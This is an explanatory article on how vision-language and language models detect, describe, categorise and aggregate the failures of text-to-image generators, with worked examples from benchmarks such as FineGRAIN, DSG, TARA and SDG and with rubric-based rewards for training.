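# Using AI models to analyse and categorise the failures of other generative models

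## What does it mean for one AI model to analyse another's failures?

A text-to-image generator is an AI model that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Generators make mistakes such as drawing the wrong number of objects, putting things in the wrong place, misspelling signs and giving hands six fingers. To correct these mistakes, developers first need to know which ones a generator makes and how often. Because generators produce images far faster than people can check them, developers use a second AI model to do much of the checking. The second model compares each image with its prompt, describes the errors and sorts them by type. Some developers also have it write new prompts that target the generator's weaknesses.

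A generator's text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of numerical vectors, and a second network builds an image from them. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, describe three designs for that second network. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step. A flow-matching model learns a straighter path from noise to image, which can take fewer steps. An autoregressive model predicts the image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. None of these designs has an explicit rule for "exactly four objects". The count has to come from a learned, continuous mapping from text to pixels, which, according to Abdoli and colleagues, is why counting, exact lettering and matching colours to the right objects stay hard whatever the design.

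An analyser is a model, or group of models, that examines a generator's outputs and reports what is wrong with them. An analyser that only gives a pass, a fail or a score is a judge. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can check an image generator because the prompt states what the image should contain. For the prompt "Three dogs", *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) has a VLM answer the question "How many dogs are in this image?" The VLM doesn't need a correct picture for comparison, and there is no single correct one, because countless different pictures satisfy the same prompt.

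### What generators still got wrong in 2026

A failure is a single output that does not meet its prompt or contains a visible defect. A failure mode is a recurring kind of failure that people can describe, such as miscounting objects. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) ran 36 generators on the same 1,000 prompts and scored the images with a vision-language model (VLM). Counting was one of the hardest skills, and scores fell quickly as prompts named more objects. People and animals were harder than food, vehicles or landmarks. Written text and unusual relative sizes or camera angles also remained difficult. The stronger generators did better overall, but roughly the same things were hard for all of them.

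Those scores came from a model, but Sam Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026) checked images by hand in *LogicVal*. Their prompts described simple scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each prompt fixed the number of objects and added one, three or six constraints, such as "every cube has a sphere behind it". Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image satisfied 85% of the prompts with one constraint, 48% of those with three and 20% of those with six. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 were 58%, 20% and 0%. Both generators ran at low-cost settings with one image per prompt, and there were only 25 satisfiable prompts at each of the two harder levels, so the decline as constraints were added is more reliable than the exact rates.

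Image generators fail almost completely when asked for large numbers of objects. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tests requested counts from 1 to 100 and scores the results on a scale where 1 means an exact count. No commercial system scored above 0.75 when asked for 1 to 25 objects of one kind, and none scored above 0.16 when asked for 76 to 100. Some of the images are old (OpenAI's date from early 2025), and the automatic counts become less reliable above 50.

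### Errors against the prompt and visual defects

A generated image can fail to follow its prompt, for example by showing four cups instead of three, or it can contain a visual defect, such as a six-fingered hand, that is wrong whatever the prompt was. Either kind of failure can occur without the other. In the single-constraint test by Sam Abraham and colleagues, the open model FLUX.1-dev rendered objects without deformity in 86% of images but satisfied fewer than 4% of the prompts. A developer who checked only image quality would have missed most of these failures.

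*SalArt-VQA* (2026) sorts visual defects into types that include wrong numbers of small parts (fingers, teeth, wheels), extra or missing limbs, malformed parts, and impossible shadows, reflections or supports. Generators seem to do worst on bodies. For *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), 23 people examined 600 images from three generators. The images that most of them found free of defects included 136 of objects and scenes but only 18 of people and hands.

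The distinction matters for an analyser because the prompt sets the standard for judging prompt errors but usually not for judging defects. The analyser itself has to supply the knowledge that, for example, a hand has five fingers, and *WeLM-Image* (2026), a report on a generator trained with VLM feedback, calls general-purpose VLMs "relatively weak at recognizing malformed structures directly". Several evaluators therefore assess prompt errors and defects separately. Marjit and colleagues derive one set of questions mainly from the prompt and another from a list of the objects that appear in the image. Abdoli and colleagues give points for each requirement that an image meets and subtract points for each defect that the generator added. Garbled lettering on a sign that the prompt asked for is both a prompt error and a defect, and Abdoli and colleagues count it as both.

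### Five steps from an image to a new test case

"Analysing failures" covers five different operations, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

| Step | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | a prompt and its image | a pass or a fail |
| Describe | the prompt and the failed image | a statement of what is wrong, and where |
| Categorise | the description and a taxonomy (a list or tree of failure modes) | a label |
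| Aggregate | results and labels from many images | a diagnosis: which failure modes the generator has, and how often |
| Write test cases | the diagnosis | new prompts, each with criteria for checking its output |

A generator given the prompt "three red cups to the left of a blue plate" might draw four red cups, correctly placed beside a blue plate. To detect the failure, an analyser needs something definite to check, often a rubric, which is a set of separately checkable criteria for one prompt. Here it might have five: there are exactly three cups, the cups are red, there is a plate, the plate is blue, and the cups are to the left of the plate. *APT* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses and retrains generators automatically, in which a language model writes such rubrics. One rubric, for a picture of two puppies on an exam table, includes "Verify that exactly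 two puppies are present". A VLM then marks each criterion 1 if it is met and 0 if not. The cups image gets 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and under a strict rule the single 0 makes it a failure. If the VLM miscounts and sees three cups, the image passes and no later step can recover the failure.

A description specifies how an image failed a criterion. For example, "not exactly three cups" could mean two cups, four cups or only broken pieces, whereas "the image shows four red cups, and the prompt specifies three" identifies which of these occurred. A good description also locates the failure in the image. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), which repairs prompts rather than generators, uses one VLM in a single pass to check whether the image clearly violates the prompt, name the type of failure, point to the visual evidence and explain which words led to the error.

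To categorise the error, the analyser matches the description to a taxonomy. Abdoli and colleagues use eleven codes, including one for miscounts, one for wrong spatial relations and one for colours or materials attached to the wrong object. The four cups go under miscounts. Even this simple case is debatable, because the list also has a code for unrequested elements, and an extra cup arguably fits that too. Without a rule for such cases, an analyser may categorise the same error differently on different occasions.

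One image with an extra cup could be an accident, so the next step is to aggregate over many images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator gets the quantity wrong in 40 of 100 prompts that state one, and the position wrong in 5 of another 100 that state one. The diagnosis is then a 40% failure rate on counting and a 5% failure rate on position. Calculating these rates requires counting the passes as well as the failures, since 40 miscounts among 4,000 counting prompts would be a failure rate of only 1%. *WeLM-Image* tracks pass rates separately for each kind of requirement because improvement in a common category could otherwise hide a persistent failure in a rare one.

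New test cases can then narrow down the weakness. The generator may miscount everything, miscount only when the prompt also specifies a position, or tend to draw cups in fours. Three prompts would help to tell these possibilities apart: "three red cups" without the plate, "three green apples to the left of a white bowl" and "five red cups to the left of a blue plate". Each new prompt needs its own rubric.

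A developer can use the test cases to measure the generator again, or to train it. Post-training is further training of an already trained generator, here mostly by reinforcement learning: the generator produces images, each image receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring images become more likely. That score is the reward. Zhang and colleagues compute it as the mean of the rubric answers,

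$$r(x,p)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{\rho\in R}V(x,p,\rho),$$

where $x$ is the image, $p$ the prompt, $R$ its rubric, and $V(x,p,\rho)$ the VLM's answer, 1 or 0, on criterion $\rho$. With the five criteria above, the image with four cups earns 4/5 = 0.8 and a correct image earns 1. The whole incentive to draw the right number of cups is that difference of 0.2.

Published systems divide the work differently, and their names for the parts can mislead. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the Diagnosis Agent runs the yes/no checks on a sample of 120 prompts and lists the results. A different component, built on the language model GPT-5.4, uses that list to identify the recurring weaknesses and write the next training prompts.

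### What a single score leaves out

A cheaper option for developers is to compute one number per image. To produce an image-text similarity score, a model such as CLIP converts the image and the text into one vector each. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and a higher value should mean a better match. A preference score comes from a model trained on people's choices between images, and it predicts which image people would favour.

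Either number combines all the requirements of the prompt, so if the cups image had scored low, a developer could not have told whether the count, the colour or the position was wrong. Hayes and colleagues make the same point with "Six oval stones", where a poor rating may reflect the count or the shape. Even an accurate score loses this information. According to hand-checked figures from Sam Abraham and colleagues, GPT-Image-2 satisfied 58% of single-constraint prompts. When they ignored the total number of objects and looked only at the logical constraint, its rate rose to 83%, while that of Gemini-3-Pro-Image rose only from 85% to 89%. Much of GPT-Image-2's apparent weakness in logic was therefore due to counting errors, which a developer at OpenAI would want to know before choosing training data.

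Total scores can also make two generators look more alike than they are. On 48 very hard prompts, Abdoli and colleagues scored Gemini 3 Pro Image at 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 at 82.3. According to the error codes, Gemini invented objects more often and FLUX.2 violated physics more often. The comparison was small, employees of one company ran it, and no humans checked the verdicts, so it is more useful as an example of the problem than as a ranking of the products.

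Worse, similarity scores often fail to register the error at all. Sam Abraham and colleagues found that the score averaged 0.22 both for images that satisfied their prompts and for images that did not. The cups prompt combines two known weaknesses, quantity and position. On quantity, *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) compared number words with "fewer" and "more" and found no steady rise or fall in similarity as the numbers grew; "zero" was closest to both. On position, *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) tested whether captions as people write them could separate left from right, and measured 0.48 to 0.56, about the level of guessing. The image vectors did carry the information, but the caption vectors did not align with it.

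Preference scores do little better on prompts that contain a negation, such as "a non-red cup". *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human labels on such prompts, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 for perfect agreement. No similarity or preference score got above 0.28, whereas the best VLM reached 0.63 when it answered a separate question about each requirement in the prompt.

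### What the work costs by hand

People can do all five steps themselves, and for a long time they did. In the routine that Zhang and colleagues call labour-intensive, practitioners look for weaknesses, collect or synthesise training data to address them, adjust the data mixture and repeat. They also have to start over for each generator, because one may render text well and count badly while another does the reverse, and a diagnosis goes out of date once training has changed the generator.

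Labelling alone takes a lot of people. Elfatairy and colleagues had 36 annotators label 600 images, with three labels per image and a separate yes/no question for each object and each requirement. At their average of 4.66 questions per image, that makes about 8,400 answers. Their full experiment produced 211,200 images, which would need nearly three million answers at the same rate. They used the human labels to validate an automatic checker, which then labelled the full set. The VLMs that agreed with people about as well as the checker did took between half a second and 3.3 seconds per image, so one graphics processor could label the full set in roughly one to eight days.

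Wadhwa and colleagues had three people count the objects in 14,400 images, about 0.14% of the more than ten million their experiment produced. Human counts are also an imperfect standard. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement between the three was 0.82 for requests of up to 25 objects and 0.33 for requests above 75. In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 human annotations. They found that VLMs ranked images about as well as people did, but that people were still indispensable for tagging specific errors.

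AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people with limited time supervise outputs that are too numerous or too hard to check directly. Image generators mostly pose the problem of quantity, since anyone can see that a picture contains four cups. It is debatable whether automating such easy checks counts as scalable oversight.

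## How does a vision-language model sort an image's errors into known categories?

An analyser's job is easiest when people have already written the taxonomy, because it only has to identify which of the listed kinds of failure an image shows. Many systems do most of this sorting from the text of the prompt. A language model breaks the prompt into small checkable parts and gives each part a category. The VLM then answers a question about each part, and if the answer shows that the image got that part wrong, the error is given the part's category.

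### Splitting the prompt into questions

This design goes back to *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). For the prompt "A photo of three dogs", the language model GPT-3 lists the elements "photo", "three" and "dogs", assigns each to one of twelve categories (counting for "three", animals for "dogs") and writes two questions about each. For "three", the questions are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", the second with choices from one to four. A separate question-answering model then answers every question from the prompt alone, and the system drops any question where the two models' answers differ. Human reviewers found only 7 of 1,000 remaining questions unreasonable.

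A VLM answers the remaining questions from the image, and the image's score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. Averaging by category gives a simple diagnosis of where a generator fails. On a benchmark of 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, Hu and colleagues found that the generators of the time did well on colours and materials but struggled with counting, spatial relations and scenes with several objects. The total score also followed human ratings more closely than CLIP's image-text similarity score did, with a rank correlation of 0.60 against CLIP's 0.33.

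The quality of the labels depends on the questions. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (DSG; Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes two common faults. If a VLM answers "no" to "is there a blue motorcycle?", the motorcycle may be missing or the wrong colour, so the failure can't be assigned to one category. And if a system asks both "is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?", one missing motorcycle counts as two failures. DSG therefore uses a language model to break the prompt into atomic statements, each about one entity, one attribute, one relation or one property of the whole image, and then to turn each statement into a yes/no question. Experts who checked the questions for 30 prompts judged 96.5% of DSG's to be atomic and 97.5% to be unique, compared with 78.5% and 65.4% of TIFA's.

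Some questions still could not be answered from any picture. For example, from a prompt about giraffes in "their enclosure", the language model generated a question about whether the enclosure belonged to the giraffes.

### When one answer depends on another

Suppose a generator receives the prompt "three red cups to the left of a blue plate" and draws three red cups but no plate. The criteria "the plate is blue" and "the cups are to the left of the plate" make no sense without a plate, but a VLM will usually answer them anyway. If it answers "no" to both, the diagnosis lists a missing object, a wrong colour and a wrong position, although the generator made only one mistake. If it answers "yes" to both, the diagnosis counts two successes that never happened. Cho and colleagues found that VLMs often answered that an image contained no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue.

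DSG prevents this by having the language model also record which statements depend on which. "The plate is blue" depends on "there is a plate", and the statement about position depends on both the plate and the cups. When the VLM rejects a statement, the system skips the statements that depend on it. The diagnosis for the cups image then lists only one error, the missing object.

The score depends on how skipped criteria are counted. Of the five criteria for the cups prompt, the image meets two and fails one, and two are skipped. A lenient rule drops the skipped criteria from the total, so the image scores 2/3, or 0.67. A strict rule keeps them in the total and counts them as zero, so it scores 2/5, or 0.4. Under the lenient rule, an image with the plate in the wrong colour and the wrong place would score 3/5, or 0.6, which is lower than the score for leaving the plate out. *One Rewrite to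 Fix Them All?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the strict rule.

The paper also gives an example that shows a drawback of the strict rule. The prompt asked for a studio shot of vines forming the words "knowledge is power". The VLM answered that there were no vines, but also that the vines had the shape of text, were sprouting and were in the centre. Those three answers depended on the vines being present, so they earned no points, and the image scored 0 out of 6. Skipping makes the answers consistent, but makes the score depend heavily on the questions about whether objects are present. If the VLM was wrong about the vines, that one mistake lost the image four of its six points.

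### FineGRAIN's 27 failure modes

Questions written from ordinary prompts test only what those prompts mention, and Hayes and colleagues argue that generators now handle much of this easily. For FineGRAIN, they started instead from users' complaints about image generators, which they sorted into 11 groups and then split into 27 failure modes. The text group, for instance, has separate modes for short text, long text and text in a particular style. They then wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand to provoke each mode, and tagged every prompt with exactly one mode.

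One counting prompt specifies "exactly two red apples and precisely three yellow bananas" on a plate. A language model (Llama 3 70B) fills in the question template for the counting failure mode, "Count how many [object] are there?", once for the apples and once for the bananas. A VLM (Molmo-72B in the main experiments) answers from the image. The language model then compares the answers with the prompt and returns a verdict (1 if the failure mode is present, 0 if not), a score for ranking images, and an explanation. In its explanation for a sign that should have read "Each stone, each artifact tells a story of a time long past", the language model quoted the generator's garbled version and identified the added words.

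The counting template omits the expected number because Hayes and colleagues found that, for certain failure modes, also showing the VLM the original prompt made it more likely to confirm that the image was correct. The physics template does not avoid this problem. It asks whether the image shows what natural laws would produce, "based on the prompt", so the VLM has to decide whether the image is correct rather than report an observation that the language model can compare with the prompt.

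Five open generators each produced one image per prompt, 3,750 in all, and people graded every image. The table gives the percentage that passed for some of the modes and for all 27 together.

| Failure mode | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours on the right objects | 93 | 97 | 97 | 40 |
| Social relations | 85 | 65 | 8 | 35 |
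| Short text | 64 | 48 | 20 | 0 |
| Texture on the right objects | 43 | 63 | 37 | 23 |
| Negation | 25 | 46 | 18 | 46 |
| Counting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 27 modes | 51 | 40 | 24 | 21 |

The averages in the bottom row don't show how much each generator's results varied by category. FLUX.1-dev had the best average, though a mediocre one. It nearly always put colours on the right objects but never passed a counting prompt, and it scored below Stable Diffusion 3.5 on textures and negation. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Stable Diffusion XL had similarly poor averages, but Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was far better at colours and far worse at social relations and negation, so the two would need different training data.

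These generators are old, and the percentages depend on how hard the prompts are. When Hayes and colleagues varied the length of the requested text, FLUX.1-dev rendered it correctly in 84% of images at three tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 40% at ten, 4% at twenty and none at fifty. The "0% on long text" result therefore applies to texts of a certain length, and merging short and long text into one category would have given a percentage somewhere in between, depending on the mix of prompts.

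The VLMs were also graded against the human labels. Across all the modes, Molmo-72B agreed with people on 76.5% of images, InternVL3-78B on 75.5% and Pixtral-124B on 74.2%. People marked about two-thirds of the 3,750 images as failures, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have agreed with them about 67% of the time. If the VLMs' test images had a similar mix, the VLMs did only 7 to 10 points better than that.

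The combined system of VLM and language model was tested on a harder set of prompts, where at least one generator had succeeded and at least one had failed. It agreed with people 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore, a single number that estimates how likely an image is to show what its prompt describes. Agreement varied widely by failure mode. The system disagreed with people more often than it agreed on surreal scenes, perhaps because people have no clear standard for judging them. Hayes and colleagues report near-human performance on counting and long text, but people had marked every image in the main results for those two modes as a failure, so the high agreement may mostly reflect a tendency to mark images as failures.

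In FineGRAIN, the prompt determines the failure category, and the VLM only checks whether that one kind of failure occurred, so it doesn't sort errors in the everyday sense. If an image has the right number of apples but a badly deformed plate, asking how many apples there are won't reveal the problem with the plate.

### Labels that determine the repair

Liu and colleagues let one image have several failures of different types, and they use the types to decide what to do next. Their system, Type-Aware Repair Allocation (TARA), rewrites the user's prompt and generates the image again, without retraining the generator. The VLM first marks each of DSG's statements as correct, absent (not drawn) or wrong (drawn incorrectly). A fixed table then maps the statement's category to one of eight repairable types: missing object, wrong count, wrong attribute, wrong relation, wrong action, missing or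 illegible text, style mismatch and global mismatch. The type depends only on the category, so if the prompt asks for three cups, an image with two and an image with four both get "wrong count".

Each error type has its own rewriting rule. For a wrong count, the new prompt should state the number as a word and a digit and describe the objects as separate and fully visible. For a wrong relation, it should describe a simple layout that sets the position of both objects. A language model drafts several rewrites and merges them into one prompt, which the generator uses to make one new image. TARA keeps that image only if it scores higher than the original.

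If the plate is missing from the cups image, the statement about its position is skipped and left off the list of failures. A rewrite based on that list would include the plate but not its position. TARA therefore puts skipped relations and actions back on the repair list if they are absent or wrong, but still counts them as zero in the score.

Liu and colleagues tested TARA with four generators on prompts from DSG and TIFA. The closest competitor was VisualPrompter, which also uses a VLM to find missing content but responds to every failure with the same general kind of rewrite.

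| Share of statements correct | Original prompt | VisualPrompter | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSG prompts | 68.3% | 70.8% | 76.4% |
| TIFA prompts | 76.2% | 82.8% | 85.4% |

TARA had an advantage in this comparison because the VLM that scored the final images had also decided which of TARA's images to keep. If the VLM mistakenly scored an image too high, TARA was also more likely to keep it. When four other VLMs rescored the same images, TARA's lead over VisualPrompter, averaged over both sets of prompts, fell from 4.1 points to between 2.4 and 3.2. People also compared TARA's images with those from the original prompts, but not with VisualPrompter's, in 100 cases. They judged TARA's to match the prompt better in 62% of cases for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 58% for FLUX.1-dev, and preferred the originals in 18% and 20%.

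Liu and colleagues tested whether the labels themselves helped by removing the error types and the rewrite based on them, while leaving the rest of the system in place. The score fell by 3.8 points, about as much as when they removed the rule for rejecting worse images. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the full system scored 82.8 in this experiment and 76.4 in the main one, even though the test prompts are described the same way in both. But the result is direct evidence that error categories can help improve a system's output as well as describe its failures.

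Missing objects were the most common label, at 30% of failed statements, followed by wrong relations at 27% and wrong attributes at 23%. Wrong counts made up only about 6%, even though counting is one of the hardest skills for generators, presumably because far fewer prompts state a number than name an object. A developer who read these shares as failure rates would wrongly rank counting among the smallest problems.

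Knowing the type of a failure often wasn't enough to fix it. Fewer than 30% of the failures of each type were in images for which TARA kept the rewritten version, ranging from 22.5% for text to 29.7% for missing objects. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the generators, which couldn't count several objects or write long texts however clear the prompt was.

### Marking each defect in the image

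Questions based on a prompt have two gaps: they don't say where in the image an error is, and they rarely cover visual defects that have nothing to do with the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, replace the questions with a list of defects. In their format, Structured Defect Grounding (SDG), each defect has four parts:

$$(\text{location},\ \text{type},\ \text{reason},\ \text{importance})$$

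An image can have any number of defects, including none. Each defect has a location, a type, a reason and an importance. The location is a rectangular box. The type is either "misalignment", meaning a mismatch with the prompt, or "artifact", meaning a visual defect. The reason is a short description, and the importance is a whole number from 1 to 100.

One prompt asked for a ballerina doing an upside-down star jump on a neon skateboard, and the analyser listed four errors in the resulting image. It classed three as artifacts and drew a small box around each. The two malformed hands each had an importance of 22, and the slightly distorted face had an importance of 32. The analyser classed the fourth error as a misalignment because the ballerina stood upright. This error had an importance of 95, and its box covered the whole figure.

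A general-purpose VLM can produce such a list on request, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained a small one, with four billion parameters, for the job. Their dataset, SDG-30K, has 30,096 images from four recent open generators. The 112 annotators spent about 1,085 hours in total, or roughly two minutes per image, drawing the boxes, choosing the types and writing brief reasons. They found no defects in about a quarter of the images.

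Google's Gemini 3 Pro expanded the reasons, assigned the importance scores and wrote out a line of reasoning for each image. Gemini could see the human annotations but was instructed to write as if it had found the defects itself, so the small VLM learned from justifications of answers that Gemini already had. This reasoning seems to help only with misalignments, where the image doesn't match the prompt. When the researchers left it out of the last stage of training, the VLM got worse at locating misalignments and slightly better at locating artifacts. The importance scores have more support. On 500 defects, people chose the same one of five severity levels as Gemini in 65% of cases and were at most one level away in 97%.

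A list of boxes is harder to grade than a yes or no. The evaluation protocol, SDG-Eval, first asks about the whole image: does the analyser report a given type of defect when there is one, and report none when there is none? It then pairs the analyser's boxes with the human boxes of the same type. In the stricter version, a pair counts as a match if the area that the boxes share is at least half the area that they cover together. With $M$ matches, $G$ human boxes and $P$ boxes from the analyser, the score is

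$$F_1=\frac{2M}{G+P},$$

which equals 1 only if every box on each side has a match. If people marked three defects and the analyser marked two, with one match, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. For pairs that overlap by at least a tenth, the protocol also compares the reasons and the importance scores.

The table includes 16 people who annotated the test images again without having worked on the original labels.

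| | Artifact-free images correctly reported as such | $F_1$, artifacts | $F_1$, misalignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 0.035 | 0.292 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8% | 0.200 | 0.307 |
| SDG's trained VLM | 56% | 0.263 | 0.387 |
| People annotating again | 77% | 0.278 | 0.409 |

The small VLM located defects better than GPT-5.4 and Gemini, both much larger general-purpose models, and almost as well as people. However, it had learned the annotators' habits from nearly 29,000 examples, such as how tightly to draw a box and when to merge two flaws into one, while the larger models had only the instructions. The human scores are low because two people looking at the same image often mark different flaws or draw different boxes, so a model can come close to human agreement and still be unreliable.

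The false alarms matter more for anyone who wants to use an off-the-shelf model. When asked to list defects, GPT-5.4 and Gemini reported artifacts in about nine out of ten images in which the annotators had found none. Training sharply reduced the false alarms, but the final stage, which used reinforcement learning, brought some of them back. The small VLM correctly classified about 70% of the artifact-free images before that stage and about 56% afterwards, though its boxes improved slightly.

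### From boxes to a reward

Most training by reinforcement learning gives each image a single reward, so the generator receives the same signal for a malformed hand as for the well-drawn background behind it. With boxes, the reward can vary across the image. Zhang, Yu and colleagues start with an overall score $R$ from an existing reward model and subtract penalties wherever the analyser has drawn a box. At position $(h,w)$ in the compressed grid on which the generator works, the reward is

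$$R_D(h,w)=R-\sigma\,\big[\,0.5\,W_{\text{art}}(h,w)+0.05\,W_{\text{mis}}(h,w)\,\big].$$

Here $W_{\text{art}}$ is the importance, divided by 100, of the most serious artifact whose box covers that position, or 0 if there is none. $W_{\text{mis}}$ is defined the same way for misalignments. The generator makes eight images for each prompt, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their overall scores.

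In the ballerina image, background positions lose nothing. Most of her body is inside the misalignment box only and loses $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$ standard deviations. Her raised hand is also inside an artifact box, so it loses a further $0.5\times0.22=0.11$, or 0.1575 in total. The upright pose is a much more serious error than the hand, but it subtracts less at each position. The misalignment weight is deliberately smaller because misalignment boxes cover about ten times the area of artifact boxes on average, and would dominate the total if the weights were equal.

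The training algorithm then compares each position with the same position in the other seven images and makes the outcomes with above-average rewards more likely. This comparison is rough because a position that shows a hand in one image may show empty sky in another. The boxes can lower a position's reward by at most $0.55\sigma$, so ordinary differences in the overall score will often outweigh them.

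After 500 training steps on FLUX.1-dev, five automatic measures of image quality and prompt-following had improved by 2.4% on average. The main benefit was that the images kept looking real. Training on the overall score alone made images drift towards an illustrated look, and a fake-image detector's estimate of the probability that they were real fell by 29%, whereas with the boxes it rose by 8%. A longer run on another generator, Qwen-Image, had a similar pattern, with an average gain of 1.1%. Training on the overall score alone did better there on three of the five measures but made the images look much less real. The gains are small, and the measures are themselves model outputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report no comparison in which people judged images from the trained generators.

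People did judge a second use of the lists, in which an image editor, GPT-Image-1.5, used the boxes and reasons to try to repair the image. They preferred its repairs to those of an editor that had only the prompt in 10% of 873 cases, preferred the prompt-only repairs in 3%, and judged the rest to be ties. The number of defects the analyser found fell by 38% with the lists and 31% without them, so most of the improvement came from the editor rather than the diagnosis.

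### What each format can record

The formats differ in what they label, and this determines which questions a developer can answer with them.

| | FineGRAIN | TARA | SDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a label | the image, for one failure mode chosen in advance | each statement in the prompt | each defect |
| Fixed categories | 27 | 8 | 2 |
| Location | no | no | a box |
| Severity | one score per image | no | 1 to 100 per defect |
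| Defects unrelated to the prompt | only if the template asks | no | yes |
| Record of what the generator got right | yes | yes | no |

Suppose the image for the cups prompt contains four red cups, one with a handle that melts into its side, and a cat that the prompt didn't ask for. FineGRAIN, with a counting prompt, would report a counting failure and explain that there are four cups. TARA would report a wrong count and mark the colours, the plate and the position as correct. Neither would mention the handle or the cat, because nothing in the prompt would lead them to check for either. SDG could list all three errors, and its importance scores could show that the handle matters least. But its fixed categories would put both the extra cup and the cat under "misalignment", and only the free-text reasons would show that the extra cup was a counting error.

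Boxes also work better for errors with an obvious location, such as a melted handle, than for errors without one, such as a missing plate or a wrong count. When there are four cups instead of three, no particular cup is the wrong one.

The last row of the table affects the diagnosis most, because calculating a failure rate requires counting passes as well as failures. FineGRAIN and TARA record both because they start from a checklist. An SDG list contains only defects, so it gives the number of defects per image but not the failure rate for a skill, unless something else identifies which skills each prompt required.

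All three formats can also put a failure in a correct category that is too broad to be useful. Suppose a generator draws every clock at ten past ten, whatever time the prompt states. TARA would label each case a wrong attribute and SDG would label it a misalignment, while FineGRAIN has no failure mode for it. The developer would see a somewhat higher failure rate in a large category, but the labels would not show that the failures involved clocks.

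## How can an analyser find failure modes that nobody listed?

An analyser needs to work without a finished list of categories to notice unexpected failures, such as a generator drawing every clock at ten past ten. Researchers have tried three approaches. The first is to collect errors, have a language model describe them, and group the descriptions. The second is to search thousands of possible prompts for ones that fail. The third and most recent is to train a model to ask questions that another model answers wrongly. Several of these methods examine language models or VLMs, so their results are evidence about the procedures but not about how image generators fail.

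### Sentences that an encoder confuses

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, introduced MultiMon, a system that finds failures of image generators without generating any images. Many generators of the time used CLIP's text encoder to turn prompts into vectors. If CLIP gives "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" nearly the same vector, the generator can hardly draw the two differently, so at least one of the images will probably be wrong. MultiMon uses such pairs as follows:

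1. It compares every pair of sentences in a large collection, once with CLIP and once with a second text model, DistilRoBERTa, which serves as the standard for whether two sentences mean the same.
2. Among the pairs whose similarity under DistilRoBERTa is below 0.7, it keeps the 150 with the highest similarity under CLIP.
3. It gives these pairs to a language model such as GPT-4 and asks what general types of failure they show.
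4. For each type, it asks a language model to write new pairs (82 in the main experiment) and calculates how many of them have a CLIP similarity above 0.88.

The last step tests the description. If GPT-4 had named a pattern that didn't exist, or had described it too vaguely, few of the new pairs would confuse CLIP. From two collections of sentences, GPT-4 named 14 types of failure, including negation, quantifiers such as "few" and "many", numbers, and spatial relations. For 12 of the 14, at least half of the new pairs confused CLIP.

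Tong and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was just repeating these weaknesses from its training data by asking it for failure types without supplying any pairs. It produced only 2 of the 14, and on average only 29% of the pairs written from those descriptions passed. The failure types found also depended on which sentences were used. Differences in time ("will", "did") emerged only from a collection of image captions, and differences in number only from the other collection.

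To test whether confusing CLIP leads to wrong images, the researchers took 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a version that started from random captions, and ran each pair through one of four image generators. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which version a pair came from, matched each image to one of the two prompts or to neither. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20% of the others. The same weaknesses appeared in other media. A video generator showed "a wind turbine at rest" spinning, and a 3D generator put eight chairs at a table instead of four. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often such failures occur.

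Newer generators often use other encoders, and MultiMon's results carried over to some of these generators. About 70% of 27 prompts taken from the paper's figures also failed on DALL-E 3 and on DeepFloyd, which uses the text encoder T5. These prompts had already produced striking errors on other generators, so the rate for ordinary MultiMon prompts could be lower. A more basic limit is that the method detects only failures that begin in the text encoder. If the encoder represents "half past four" correctly and the image network still draws ten past ten, no pair of sentences will reveal the error.

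### Describing each error, then grouping the descriptions

A more direct method is to look at the faulty outputs themselves. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, do this for systems that produce text, such as translators and question-answering systems. Their algorithm starts with outputs that have already received a low score and builds a report one error at a time:

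1. A language model receives the task, the correct answer and the faulty output. It analyses them and states the single most important problem in one or two sentences.
2. The first problem becomes the first issue type in the report, with a name, a short description and a count of 1.
3. For each later problem, the language model receives the statement of the problem together with the report so far, and decides whether the problem belongs to an existing type.
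4. If it does, the count of that type goes up by 1. If not, the language model writes a name and description for a new type, which starts with a count of 1.

The output is a table of issue types and the number of errors in each. Leaving the categories open helps, as one example shows. On a set of questions about dates, a simple system built on the language model Llama 3.1 scored 4%. The largest issue type in the report, with 29 errors, was "Correct response judged as wrong". The system wrote answers such as "(A) 10/15/1924", but the scoring program accepted only "(A)". A taxonomy of reasoning errors would not have included a category for this scoring fault. After the researchers revised the system twice, using only these reports, it scored 62%.

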